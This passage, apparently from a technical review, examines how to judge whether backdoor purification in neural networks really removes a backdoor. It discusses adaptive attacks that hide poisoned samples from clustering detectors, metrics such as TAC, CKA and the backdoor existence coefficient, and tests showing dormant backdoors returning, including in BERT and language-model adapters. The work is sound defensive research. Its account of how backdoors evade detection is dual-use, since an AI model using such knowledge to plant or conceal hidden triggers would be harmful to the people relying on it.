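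PCA and t-SNE do not use information about which images are poisoned. Qi and colleagues gave this information to a support vector machine (SVM), which searches for the flat boundary that best divides two groups, and plotted each image's distance from that boundary. They call this an oracle view. The adaptive attacks brought poisoned samples closer to the boundary, and for the attack with several triggers, the SVM could not fully separate the groups. The poisoned and clean samples were still distributed differently.

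That remaining difference may be partly due to chance, because the plots appear to use the same images that the SVM was fitted to, and fitting a boundary to known labels produces some separation by chance. A ResNet-20 has 64 features before its classifier, and the early experiments used about 250 mislabelled samples. Even if these did not differ from 5,000 clean images, the averages of the two groups would typically be about half a standard deviation apart along the best-fitting direction. The overlap is more trustworthy, since it remained even on images that the SVM was apparently fitted to separate.

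Another result from the early experiments is firmer evidence that a difference can remain when the clusters merge on a plot. SPECTRE, which works without information about which samples are poisoned, found 95.1% of the mislabelled samples from the adaptive blended attack, even though the PCA plot had shown much less separation than for the ordinary blended attack. Retraining without the samples SPECTRE flagged lowered the ASR from 53.9% to 2.7%. When there were only 150 mislabelled samples, SPECTRE missed most of them, which fits Qi and colleagues' observation that larger numbers are easier to detect.

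### Mixed features and a high attack success rate

In their 2026 paper on unlearning, Zhu and colleagues strengthened Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch so that training also pulled the triggered images' features towards those of the target class. In t-SNE plots of the two resulting networks, made before any purification, they found triggered images and clean target-class images "highly entangled". The attack success rates were 81.4% and 92.2%, and clean accuracy was above 92% in both networks.

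Zhu and colleagues' own defence then reduced the ASRs to 2.3% and 9.6%, but clean accuracy fell to about 75%. They attribute the loss to the same entanglement, which makes it hard to remove the backdoor without damaging the network's ability to recognise the target class.

Backdoors can also escape notice when the attacker makes no special effort to hide the cluster:

- *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that poisoned and clean features do not separate well on CIFAR-10 when the trigger is a single pixel.
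- *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025), a study of speech language models, includes an attack whose poisoned samples form no apparent cluster in a PCA plot.
- *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, warns that simple spectral filters fail against attacks that leave the labels correct, because the poisoned samples lie on or near the ordinary data.
- The Blended attack at 1% poisoning is another case, as the plots made for feature shift tuning showed.

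A plot without a separate cluster is therefore not evidence that the backdoor is gone. t-SNE can fail to show a cluster that exists in the features, and with these attacks the features of triggered inputs may be barely separated from those of the target class. In that case, even the plot made before the repair shows no separate cluster.

Triggered images returning to their original classes in the plot is stronger evidence of a repair, because it is hard to reconcile with a high ASR. Adap-Patch, for example, has an ASR of 97.5% and a clean accuracy of 91.9%. If errors on ordinary images are spread evenly over the wrong classes, the network labels 97.5% of triggered frogs as aeroplanes, but only 0.9% of ordinary frogs. Guessing that a frog carries the trigger whenever the network labels it an aeroplane, and not otherwise, would then be right about 98% of the time.

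If a backdoor makes a network classify triggered frogs as aeroplanes, the features that enter the classifier must differ between triggered and clean frogs, even if no plot shows the difference. An attacker can hide triggered frogs among aeroplanes, but hiding them equally well among clean frogs in the classifier's input features would stop the attack from working.

### The choice of layer

Poisoned inputs can form a visible cluster in a later layer but not in an earlier one. In *DUP*, a 2026 paper on language models, Hu, Ding and colleagues planted a backdoor in BERT, which processes text through a stack of layers. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and the trigger was a rare word such as "cf". The features of clean and poisoned reviews were heavily mixed in layer 1 but formed separate clusters in layer 5. A plot of layer 1 alone would have shown heavy mixing even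 though the network still had its backdoor.

Deeper layers don't always separate triggered images from ordinary ones more clearly. In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li measured the cosine similarity between an image's features and the average features of the target class at each layer of image networks. In the second half of the network, ordinary target-class images approached this average first, and triggered images caught up once the trigger took effect. The gap was widest at one of the later layers, but not always at the last one before the classifier.

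When Jebreel and colleagues used the BadNets attack on a network for German traffic signs, triggered and ordinary images had similar features by the end of the feature extractor. Activation clustering, which uses that part of the network, detected 99.52% of BadNets samples on CIFAR-10 but 0.30% on the traffic signs. Its average detection rate over six attacks was 96.94% on CIFAR-10 and 24.74% on the traffic signs. Jebreel and colleagues built a detector that combines three layers near the point where the features of triggered and ordinary images differ most. It found 98.09% of triggered samples on CIFAR-10 and 100% on the traffic signs, and wrongly flagged 1.34% and 5.92% of ordinary samples. The datasets also differ in other ways, so the choice of layer may not explain the whole drop in activation clustering's results.

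Purification papers usually plot the last layer before the classifier, where the trigger may already have made the features of a frog image resemble those of an aeroplane. Plotting several layers would show where the triggered images separate from the other images, provided that the researcher chooses the layers before seeing the plots. Otherwise, the researcher could easily publish only the plot with the most mixing.

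### Training a classifier to find the trigger

PCA and spectral signatures rely on large variation, which the trigger may not cause. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) gives an example from a language model that reasons in vectors instead of words. The paper reports AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random triggered input above a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. A spectral check had an AUC of 0.992 when the model had partly learned the backdoor, but only 0.587 once it had fully learned it. By then, the direction of greatest variation matched the ordinary classes. Another probe of the features reached 0.985, so they probably still contained a trace of the backdoor.

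A linear classifier doesn't need the trigger to cause most of the variation, because it learns from examples labelled "triggered" and "ordinary". One common form, logistic regression, estimates

P(triggered) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(**a** · **z** + c)))

Training sets the weights **a** and the constant c. Suppose the trigger shifts every image's features by 1 unit along a direction in which they have a standard deviation of 0.25. The averages for images with and without the trigger are then four standard deviations apart in that direction. If the features are normally distributed, a threshold halfway between the averages classifies about 98% of images correctly. This holds even if the features vary twenty times as much in other directions, which PCA's first components would capture.

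The researcher has to score the classifier on images it was not trained on. A flat boundary in 512 dimensions can almost always separate 500 images perfectly, even if their labels are random, so a training accuracy of 100% would mean nothing.

On CIFAR-10, a researcher could take the 9,000 test images outside the target class and add the trigger to half of the images in each class, so that each image appears only once. The researcher would then train the classifier on half of the 9,000 images and test it on the other 4,500. If the trigger had no effect on the features, the test accuracy would be 50%, give or take about 1.5 percentage points. In a stricter version, the researcher would train the classifier on eight classes and test it on the ninth, which shows whether the trigger shifts the features of different kinds of image in a similar way.

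The clean reference model's accuracy is again the baseline, because an accuracy well above 50% doesn't by itself prove that a backdoor remains. A trigger that covers the whole image, as in Blended or SIG, may be easy to detect even in the clean model. The researcher must train a new classifier for each network because the same feature can represent different things in different networks, but should use the same images and settings each time.

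An unrelated patch of the same size is a useful control. Suppose a classifier detects the attacker's patch from the purified network's activations with 95% accuracy and the unrelated patch with only 65%, while both figures are about 65% for the clean reference model. The purified network then still responds distinctively to the attacker's patch. If instead both patches are detected with 95% accuracy in the purified network, the repair may have made it more sensitive to patches in general.

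A trigger may cause a distinctive internal response without changing the predicted label. In *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, a partly learned backdoor with an ASR of 63% changed the model's internal states on all 200 triggered inputs tested, yet 74 of them still produced correct answers. A purified network could similarly keep a trace of the trigger that doesn't affect its final classifier's output. Conversely, when a linear classifier finds no difference, that result covers only one trigger and one layer, and the classifier may miss a difference that isn't linearly separable.

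Accuracy is also a poor measure of the size of a large shift. A classifier can separate two groups with almost 100% accuracy whether they are 10 or 100 standard deviations apart. A repair might therefore remove nine tenths of the trigger's effect without changing the accuracy, which is a reason to compare the activations themselves, as the backdoor existence coefficient does.

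## Comparing activations with a clean reference model

A researcher can find out how much of the trigger's effect a repair has removed by comparing the activations of the same neurons in the backdoored, purified and clean networks, with and without the trigger.

### Malware with and without the trigger

Nguyen and colleagues made this comparison for PBP. Their network had four fully connected layers and classified Windows programs as malicious or benign. The backdoor made it label malware as benign when the trigger was present. They trained a clean network with the same settings on the unaltered data.

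They began by ranking the backdoored network's neurons. Let L be the average loss on triggered malware when the correct answer is "malicious". This loss is high while the backdoor works, because the network gives the wrong answer. A neuron's backdoor sensitivity is

sensitivity = L(whole network) − L(network without that neuron)

If L is 6.0 for the whole network and 4.5 without a particular neuron, that neuron's sensitivity is 1.5. Nguyen and colleagues kept the most sensitive 20% of neurons in each layer. They acknowledge that scoring neurons one at a time can misjudge those that work together.

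They then plotted how these neurons responded to malware with and without the trigger. After fine-tuning, the two distributions nearly matched, as they did in the clean network.

They compared the distributions by eye. A simple numerical measure would be the average shift the trigger causes in a neuron's activation, divided by the neuron's normal standard deviation. Suppose this shift is 4.0 standard deviations in the backdoored network, 0.5 in the purified one and 0.1 in the clean one. The excess over the clean network has fallen from 3.9 to 0.4, so purification has removed about 90% of it.

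A number would be useful here because two distributions can look alike on a plot while the backdoor still works some of the time. PBP did not fully stop the attack. On the Windows data, it lowered the ASR from about 99% to between 15% and 18%, depending on the poisoning rate, and reduced clean accuracy by about 2.5 points. This was a large improvement over five other fine-tuning methods, which left the ASR above 99%, but roughly one triggered program in six still passed as benign.

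The choice of neurons also makes the clean and backdoored networks more likely to look different. Nguyen and colleagues picked the neurons that mattered most to the backdoor in the backdoored network, then looked at the same positions in the clean one. Unless both networks started from the same random weights, this compares the backdoored network's most trigger-sensitive neurons with a more or less random set from the clean network. Ranking the neurons separately in each network would be fairer.

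### Features before and after a filter

*Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared features before and after a repair without a clean network. The defence freezes the backdoored network and inserts one small trainable layer that filters its features. The filter also receives the label that the backdoored network predicts, because that label is the target class whenever an attack succeeds. The best version of the defence reduced the average attack success rate over seven attacks on CIFAR-10 to 0.46%, with a clean accuracy of 91.84%.

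The channels of the last convolutional layer were ranked by how strongly the trigger affected them. A channel is a group of neurons that detect the same pattern, each at a different position in the image. In the backdoored network, images with the trigger produced bright spots in the top-ranked channels. These spots were gone after the repair.

They also found the main direction of the backdoored network's features for ordinary images and for triggered images. After the repair, the triggered images' features lay mostly along the ordinary direction and only weakly along the triggered one. The features of ordinary images hardly changed.

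Both results show that the filter suppresses a response that used to be strong. Without a clean network to compare against, they don show whether the remaining response is normal. They also describe only what happens after the filter, because the layers before it are frozen and respond to the trigger exactly as they did in the backdoored network.

### Trigger-activated change

The ranking in the Neural Polarizer study used trigger-activated change, or TAC, which comes from the 2022 paper that introduced the pruning method CLP. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, define it for neuron *i* in layer *l* as

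TAC(*l*, *i*) = average over images x of [ a(x + trigger) − a(x) ]

where a is the neuron's activation. If a neuron gives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3 for three images of frogs, and 2.2, 1.9 and 2.5 once they carry the patch, the changes are 2.0, 1.5 and 2.2, and its TAC is 1.9. In the layer before the classifier, the TAC values of all 512 features together form the average of **d**, the shift that the trigger causes.

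TAC averages signed changes, so opposite changes cancel. A neuron whose activation rises by 2 for half of the images and falls by 2 for the other half has a TAC of 0, although the trigger strongly affects it every time. Averaging the absolute changes as well would reveal such neurons.

TAC is calculated separately for each network. It can show that a neuron's response fell from 1.9 to 0.3 after a repair, and calculating it for a clean network would show whether 0.3 is unusual. But TAC values are hard to compare neuron by neuron across networks that started from different random weights, so researchers instead measure the similarity between whole sets of activations.

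### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two networks by asking whether they treat the same pairs of images as similar. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Lie Detector*, use the common linear version. Both networks process the same *n* images, and the researcher subtracts each feature's average over those images. For every pair of images *i* and *j*, K(i, j) is the dot product of their two centred feature vectors, which is large and positive when the images differ from the average in the same way. Each network then has an n × n table of these values, and

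CKA = Σ K₁(i, j) K₂(i, j) / √( Σ K₁(i, j)² × Σ K₂(i, j)² )

with all sums running over every pair. The result lies between 0 and 1.

When each network has only one feature, CKA is the squared correlation between the two features. If one network gives four images the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another gives them 1, 3, 2 and 4, the correlation is 0.8 and the CKA is 0.64.

Rotating or reordering either network's features, or multiplying them all by the same number, does not change the score. A researcher can therefore use it to compare networks with different starting weights or even different architectures, which is not possible with a joint t-SNE map.

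### The backdoor existence coefficient

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, combined TAC and CKA into a single score, the backdoor existence coefficient or BEC. (Mingli Zhu led this work and the Neural Polarizer study. The 2026 paper on unlearning is by a different group, led by Zhenqian Zhu.) The calculation has three steps:

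1. In each layer of the backdoored network, use TAC to find the neurons most related to the backdoor. Select the neurons at the same positions in the purified and clean networks.
2. Run triggered images through all three networks. For the selected neurons in each layer, calculate the CKA between the purified and backdoored networks, and between the clean and backdoored networks.
3. Rescale each layer's result so that the clean network would score 0 and the backdoored network 1, then average over the layers.

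In symbols, with P for the purified network, B for the backdoored one, C for the clean one and S for their similarity in a layer,

BEC = average over layers of [ S(P, B) − S(C, B) ] / [ 1 − S(C, B) ]

The method needs a clean reference model for the rescaling. Suppose the purified network's similarity to the backdoored one is 0.80 in one layer. If the clean network's similarity is 0.30, the layer's score is 0.50/0.70, or 0.71, and most of the backdoored pattern seems to remain. If the clean network's similarity were also 0.80, the score would be 0.

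Suppose that in a second layer, the similarity to the backdoored network is 0.35 for the purified network and 0.40 for the clean one. The score is −0.05/0.60, or about −0.08. It is negative because the purified network is slightly less similar to the backdoored network than the clean one is. The BEC, averaged over the two layers, is about 0.32, which describes neither layer well, so a paper should also report the score for each layer.

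### High BEC, low attack success rate

Mingli Zhu and colleagues calculated the BEC for networks repaired with six defences against seven attacks. On CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning, several defences reduced the ASR almost to zero, but the BEC stayed high. Zhu and colleagues concluded that the backdoors were dormant rather than eliminated.

The most informative result is the contrast between SAU and FST. The average ASR was 2.09% after SAU and 2.40% after FST, so the usual score barely distinguishes them. But the BEC was notably high for FST and relatively low for SAU, as it was for FT-SAM and I-BAU. Mingli Zhu and colleagues suggest that SAU, FT-SAM and I-BAU resemble adversarial training, which changes how the network responds to disturbances, while FST mainly interrupts the activations by resetting the final classifier. The high BEC fits the t-SNE plots of FST, in which triggered images still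 formed a separate cluster.

They also displayed the activations in the last four convolutional layers, sorted by TAC. The same backdoor-related neurons were active in the backdoored and defended networks. This evidence is more direct than the BEC but harder to summarise.

A network can have both a high BEC and a low ASR, because the two measure different parts of it. Min and colleagues found that retraining only the final classifier can be enough to stop an attack. After such retraining, every earlier layer still has a BEC score of exactly 1.

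The Neural Polarizer would produce a similar result. ResNet-18 has 20 convolutional layers, and the class-conditional version of the filter sits just before the last one. The other 19 are unchanged and would each score 1, so the BEC over all 20 would be 0.95 even if the last layer scored 0. The backdoor could be counted as removed, because the filter protects the output while it stays in place, or as remaining, because taking the filter out would restore the original backdoored network. Reactivation tests are needed to show whether a high BEC predicts that a backdoor will return in other ways.

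### Seven defences and seven attacks

Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues used the BEC in 2026 to check whether their defence, BI-BAU, removes a backdoor completely. They applied BI-BAU and six other defences to ResNet-18 networks. Among the attacks, WaNet slightly warps the image, IAD and ISSBA use a different trigger for each image, and Narcissus leaves the labels of its poisoned samples correct. EP is a defence that uses pruning.

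| Defence | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | Refool | IAD | ISSBA | Narcissus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.459 | 0.191 | 0.667 | 0.469 | 0.206 | 0.434 | 0.649 |
| BTI-DBF | 0.164 | 0.164 | 0.219 | 0.143 | 0.078 | 0.021 | 0.162 |
| ANP | 0.617 | 0.593 | 0.585 | 0.316 | 0.300 | 0.299 | 0.682 |
| EP | 0.717 | 0.621 | 0.703 | 0.845 | 0.165 | 0.689 | 0.831 |
| I-BAU | 0.374 | 0.490 | 0.678 | 0.576 | 0.145 | 0.433 | 0.603 |
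| SAU | 0.173 | 0.115 | 0.177 | 0.102 | 0.107 | 0.037 | 0.098 |
| BI-BAU | 0.150 | 0.116 | 0.176 | 0.085 | 0.014 | 0.186 | 0.029 |

BI-BAU has the lowest value for five of the seven attacks, although its lead over SAU on WaNet is only 0.0001. BTI-DBF and SAU do clearly better than BI-BAU on ISSBA. Two of the BTI-DBF values are identical to four decimal places, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

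These values are not on the scale of the 2024 paper. Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues noticed that the raw BEC can fall below 0, so they passed it through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

reported value = 1 / (1 + exp(−4 × (BEC − 0.5)))

A raw BEC of 0, the score of the clean reference model, is reported as 0.12. A raw value of 0.5 stays at 0.5, and a raw value of 1 is reported as 0.88. Readers who assume the reported scale runs from 0 for "clean" to 1 for "backdoored" will therefore misjudge both ends.

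Reversing the formula recovers the raw values. The reported 0.014 for BI-BAU against IAD corresponds to a raw value of about −0.56, far outside the range of 0 to 1 that Mingli Zhu and colleagues give for the BEC. Of the 49 reported values, 11 are below 0.12, which means their raw values are negative.

The two papers also average over different layers. The 2024 definition uses all of them, while Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues used only the last ten convolutional layers, reasoning that early layers capture general features and are more easily affected by noise. So even a raw value recovered from the table can't be compared directly with one from the 2024 paper.

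### What a low BEC leaves open

A negative raw score means that the purified network is less like the backdoored one than the clean network is. The BEC compares the purified and clean networks with the backdoored one, but not with each other, so a low value doesn't show that the purified network is close to the clean one. Two towns can both be 50 kilometres from a third and still be 100 kilometres from each other. Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues nevertheless read their low values as showing that BI-BAU's networks are closer to the clean model than those of other defences. Reporting S(P, C), the similarity between the purified and clean networks, would measure this directly with almost no extra computation.

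General damage to a network could also lower its BEC, because a defence that disturbs every feature would make the network less like its backdoored original. In the 2026 experiments, the three defences with the lowest average BECs, BI-BAU, SAU and BTI-DBF, also had the lowest clean accuracies of the seven, at 85.60%, 83.82% and 85.12%, averaged over these attacks and SIG. Neural Cleanse and EP had higher BECs and clean accuracies of 89.17% and 88.02%. Removing a backdoor thoroughly may simply reduce accuracy, as Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues argue, but general damage could also explain the pattern.

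As a control to help separate these explanations, a researcher could repeat the calculation for the neurons with the lowest TAC, which have little to do with the backdoor. If their score falls as much as that of the backdoor-related neurons, the defence has changed the network in general.

The same control would help interpret high scores. A purified network usually starts as a copy of the backdoored one, so much of its activity will be similar whether or not the backdoor survives. The clean network doesn't share that starting point, and its selected neurons may have quite different roles, since the method chooses them by their position in the backdoored network. CKA doesn't depend on the order of the selected neurons, but it can't correct for selecting the wrong ones. If the low-TAC neurons and the backdoor-related ones both score 0.7, the result may reflect only the shared starting point.

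The BEC and the ASR can be only loosely related. The next table shows some of the 2026 BEC values, converted to the raw scale, beside the ASRs from the same paper, on the assumption that both describe the same repaired networks.

| Defence and attack | ASR after repair | Raw BEC |
|---|---|---|
| ANP, BadNets | 0.20% | 0.62 |
| EP, BadNets | 0.90% | 0.73 |
| I-BAU, Narcissus | 99.68% | 0.60 |
| EP, Refool | 99.30% | 0.92 |
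| EP, IAD | 42.50% | 0.09 |
| BI-BAU, IAD | 0.60% | −0.56 |

ANP almost stopped BadNets and I-BAU did nothing against Narcissus, but the two defended networks have nearly the same BEC, which fits the idea of a dormant backdoor. EP's result against IAD is harder to explain, because the network's raw BEC is close to that of a clean network, yet the attack still worked on more than 40% of triggered images. A low BEC is therefore not enough to show that a backdoor is gone, even for the original trigger.

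### A shift that centring removes

Part of the problem may be that the BEC uses only triggered images in step 2. CKA subtracts each neuron's average activation over the images it receives. If the trigger adds the same amount to a neuron's activation for every image, this subtraction removes that amount.

For example, a neuron might give 1, 2 and 3 on three images without the trigger. In the backdoored network, the trigger adds 10, so the triggered images give 11, 12 and 13. If a repair removes this shift completely, the triggered images give 1, 2 and 3 again. After centring, the values for the triggered images are −1, 0 and 1 in both networks, so their CKA is 1. The layer would score as if the backdoor were fully intact, although the trigger no longer affects the neuron.

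Real triggers don't shift every image's activations by the same amount. A strong trigger may also hide the differences between images, which would affect the CKA score. The score therefore contains information about the backdoor, but it reflects how activations differ between triggered images more than how far the trigger moves them.

Including the ordinary versions of the images would make CKA sensitive to the shift. The backdoored network then gives 1, 2, 3, 11, 12 and 13, the repaired one gives 1, 2, 3, 1, 2 and 3, and their CKA drops from 1 to about 0.03. Publishing the average TAC for all three networks would also show the size of the shift.

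CKA also gives most weight to whatever varies most. Suppose two networks share a pattern with a variance of 10, and each also has its own pattern with a variance of 1, unrelated to the other's. The numerator is then proportional to 10², or 100, and the denominator to 10² + 1², or 101, so the CKA is 0.99 even though the smaller patterns are unrelated. If the backdoor were in the smaller pattern, the score would hardly reflect it. A single image with extreme features in both networks could have the same effect as the shared pattern.

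Selecting neurons by TAC reduces this risk because it leaves out much of the activity unrelated to the trigger. Some risk remains because the selected neurons may also respond to ordinary content.

The number of images matters too. For two sets of unrelated random features, with *p* features in each and *n* images, linear CKA comes out at about

p / (p + n)

and not at 0. A selection of 100 channels with 4 × 4 positions each has 1,600 features. With 1,000 images, two unrelated sets of that size would score about 0.62, and with 9,000 images about 0.15. The features of real networks vary mostly along a few directions, which makes the effect smaller, but it is still a reason to use as many images as possible and to state the number.

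### Differences between clean networks

The BEC becomes unreliable when the backdoored network is too similar to the clean one, because its denominator, 1 − S(C, B), is then close to zero. Wang and colleagues report CKA values for the four main stages of a ResNet-18. From the first stage to the last, the values fall from 0.974 to 0.872 for clean models and from 0.945 to 0.427 for backdoored models.

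If S(C, B) took the values for backdoored models, a random change of 0.02 in S(P, B) would move the first stage's score by 0.02/0.055, or 0.36, but the last stage's by only 0.02/0.573, or 0.03. The first stage is therefore about ten times as sensitive to chance, which supports the decision to leave out the early layers. This sensitivity also suggests how a large negative score can arise. With similarities of 0.97 for the purified network and 0.98 for the clean one, a difference of only 0.01 gives a score of −0.5.

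The values for clean models also show that networks without a backdoor differ internally. A clean network's similarity to the backdoored one will vary with its random initial weights and the order of its training images, so the BEC depends on which clean network the researcher uses.

Suppose three clean networks have similarities of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50 to the backdoored network in some layer, and the purified network has a similarity of 0.45. The purified network's score is 0.21 with the first reference, 0.08 with the second and −0.10 with the third. A paper that used only one reference could therefore report either some remaining backdoor activity or a negative amount, depending on which one it used.

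With several clean networks, the researcher can also estimate the normal range of scores by treating each network in turn as the purified one and scoring it against each of the others. In this example, the three clean networks give six scores, from −0.40 to 0.29. All three of the purified network's scores fall inside that range, so they are not evidence that the layer differs from a clean one. A score of 0.71 would be well outside the range. Three networks are too few for a reliable range, but adding another requires only one more training run.

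The never-poisoned twin that Xu and colleagues describe would be a better reference than an unrelated clean network, because its neurons are more likely to have the same roles as the backdoored network's. Applying the defence to the twin as well would show how much the defence changes activations when there is no backdoor to remove.

### Comparing models from two providers

All of this is available to a researcher who planted the backdoor, but not to someone who has bought a model and has only a few clean images. Wang and colleagues designed Lie Detector for a customer who can't assume that any model is clean. The customer pays two independent providers to each train a model for the same task, then looks for inputs on which the two models give different outputs.

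The method searches for a small patch that lowers the CKA between the two models as far as possible while pushing a model's outputs towards one answer. Such a patch can exist for an ordinary model too, so the customer fine-tunes both models on a tenth of the clean data. If this lowers the patch's success rate by more than 20 percentage points, the method classes the model as backdoored, because fine-tuning tends to weaken planted backdoors.

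Wang and colleagues tested Lie Detector with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using 20 clean and 20 backdoored models for each of three attacks. It classified all of them correctly. Without the fine-tuning step, it wrongly flagged 10% of clean ResNet-18 models in a test with the Blended attack, and 20% of clean models of another design.

A customer could use the second provider's model as a stand-in for the clean reference when judging a repair. This would work less well if both providers had trained on the same poisoned public data, because their models might respond to the trigger in similar ways. The fine-tuning step also works only if the backdoor is still active. If a patch succeeds on only 2% of images after purification, its success rate can't fall by 20 points, so a dormant backdoor would pass the test.

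### Estimating the shift without the trigger

Iwahana and colleagues approach the other missing ingredient, the trigger. They estimate TAC in the layer before the classifier from clean images alone. For each class *k*, they look for the smallest single shift **s** that would make the classifier assign every clean image to that class:

minimise ½‖**s**‖² subject to (**w**ₖ − **w**ⱼ) · (**z**ᵢ + **s**) ≥ 0 for every image *i* and every other class *j*

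where **z**ᵢ stands for the features of image *i*, **w**ₖ for the classifier's weights for class *k*, and the small constants bₖ are left out, as in their formula. With 2,500 clean images and ten classes there are 22,500 conditions, but for each of the nine other classes only the image that is hardest to move matters. That leaves nine conditions, and a standard solver finds the exact answer.

If there are only two classes, the hardest image scores 12 points higher for "frog" than for "aeroplane", and the difference between the two sets of weights has length 3, then the smallest shift that closes the gap has length 12/3, or 4.

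Iwahana and colleagues expect the shift for the target class to be unusually small, because planting a backdoor moves that class's boundary towards the clean images. They therefore take the class whose **s** has an outlying length among the ten as the target, and use that **s** as an estimate of TAC. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the estimate correlated strongly with the real TAC values. They then fine-tune the network to classify images correctly even after this shift.

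A defender could run the same calculation before and after any repair. If the target class stood out before and no longer does, the boundary has probably moved back. This test requires neither the trigger nor a clean reference model.

But the calculation can miss any trace of the backdoor that remains. The smallest shift is always a weighted sum of the nine differences between the target class's weights and those of the other classes. It therefore lies within the nine of the 512 feature dimensions that affect which class scores highest. If a purified network still shifted triggered images along the other 503, neither the ASR nor the estimated TAC would reveal it. Detecting that shift requires the real trigger, or a reconstruction close enough to produce the same activations.

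## Tests of whether a removed backdoor returns

The ASR, a t-SNE plot and the BEC describe a purified network in its current state. In a reactivation test, a researcher tries to bring the backdoor back, either by briefly retraining the network with some poisoned samples or by altering the trigger without changing the network. A clean network can also learn a backdoor, and small crafted changes to an image can fool it, so a return does not by itself show that the repair left part of the backdoor in place. If the repair removed the backdoor, the purified network should resist its return about as well as a network that never had one.

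### Retraining the purified network

In a 2026 paper, Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues ran both kinds of test on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives averages over ten attacks. RNP is another pruning method, and PAM is a fine-tuning method described below.

| Defence | ASR after repair | ASR after brief retraining | ASR with altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAU | 10.8% | 77.7% | 45.7% |
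| BTI-DBF | 25.5% | 68.3% | 56.2% |
| RNP | 27.2% | 53.0% | 44.8% |
| ANP | 17.1% | 51.4% | 45.0% |
| PAM | 12.9% | 45.2% | 30.7% |
| BI-BAU | 3.9% | 12.5% | 5.8% |
| Idealised repair | 0.4% | 10.0% | 1.5% |

SAU had the second-lowest attack success rate of the six practical defences after the repair and the highest after retraining. The idealised repair fine-tunes the network on correctly labelled images that carry the real trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do this, but it gives an idea of how well a repair can resist the backdoor's return.

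Even the idealised repair did not always last. After retraining, its ASR was 70.8% for Refool and 26.1% for ISSBA, but at most 2.6% for the other eight attacks. The Refool result could mean that the repair left part of the backdoor in place, or that the test was strong enough to plant this backdoor in any network. Running the same test on a clean network would help distinguish these explanations, but the results table doesn't include one. BI-BAU's ASR on Refool was only 11.6%, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because BI-BAU trains the network to withstand disturbances and may make it harder to backdoor in general.

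BI-BAU also did less well on Tiny ImageNet, where its ASR after retraining was 31.9% on average and 96.7% for the SIG attack. Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues chose some of its settings according to the type of attack, which a defender facing an unknown backdoor could not do.

### The clean baseline

*Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) raised the question of whether a repaired network is easier to backdoor again. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) introduced the retraining test for purified networks in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* and also ran it on clean networks. The next table averages their results for four attacks on CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning.

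| Network | ASR before retraining | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, never backdoored | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| FST | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| ANP | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| PAM | 2.2% | 4.6% |
| Idealised repair | 1.3% | 2.2% |

Before retraining, the attack success rate (ASR) did not distinguish the FST networks from clean ones. After retraining, their ASRs differed by more than 90 percentage points. The clean baseline varied with the attack, from 0.2% for BadNets to 8.1% for Blended, so each attack needs its own baseline.

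In some repaired networks, the backdoor did not fully return. After I-BAU repaired networks backdoored with BadNets, the ASR returned to 100% in a ResNet-18 but only to 17.9% in a ResNet-50, compared with 4.1% for the clean ResNet-50. With 1% poisoning, a network that ANP had repaired after the Blended attack reached an ASR of 0.8%, below the clean network's 2.8%.

The two papers also report different results for the same defences. For BadNets, PAM's ASR after retraining was 3.9% in the 2024 paper and 58.1% in the 2026 one. For ANP the difference is reversed, with 100% in the 2024 paper and 3.6% in the 2026 one. Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues attribute PAM's failures to its reliance on BTI-DBF, which reconstructs triggers poorly when backdoor and ordinary features are entangled. That doesn't explain its result on BadNets, whose trigger is easy to reconstruct. Heavier pruning may partly explain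 ANP's lower ASR in the 2026 experiment, where it reduced clean accuracy by 3.8 points, compared with only 0.3 in the earlier one. The networks and test details also differed.

### How strong the test should be

Min and colleagues deliberately kept their test weak, because a stronger one would have considerably raised the attack success rate of clean networks and made the comparison unreliable.

In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) studied backdoors in adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a language model to customise it. Removing the direction most closely linked to the trigger lowered the ASR from 60.4% to 0%. One round of retraining raised it to 100%, while the clean base model stayed at 0%. After a second round, the base model also reached 100%, so a researcher who ran only the longer test would find no difference between a poorly repaired model and one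 that had never been poisoned.

The choice of clean model also mattered. A model with an adapter trained only on harmless data reached 41.7% after two rounds, so ordinary training had made it more resistant than the bare base model. The fairest comparison is therefore with a clean model that had the same ordinary training as the purified one.

Testing at several strengths avoids having to pick the right one in advance. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) did this for models that process images and text. The ASR rose quickly after two pruning defences and much more slowly after the paper's own method, OrthoPurify. This shows that OrthoPurify's repair lasted longer, but the comparison included only an undefended model and no clean one, so it doesn't show whether the repair was complete.

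### Distance from the backdoored weights

Min and colleagues explain the return of backdoors by how close a purified network's weights remain to the backdoored ones. They mixed the two sets of weights in varying proportions:

W(t) = (1 − t) W₀ + t W₁

where W₀ stands for the backdoored weights and W₁ for the purified ones. At t = 0 the mixture is the backdoored network, and at t = 1 it is the purified one. With ordinary defences, the ASR had already climbed above 20% by the time the mixture contained somewhat more than half of the backdoored weights. With the idealised repair it stayed at or below 2% there, and the backdoor reappeared only when more than 80% of the mixture came from the backdoored network.

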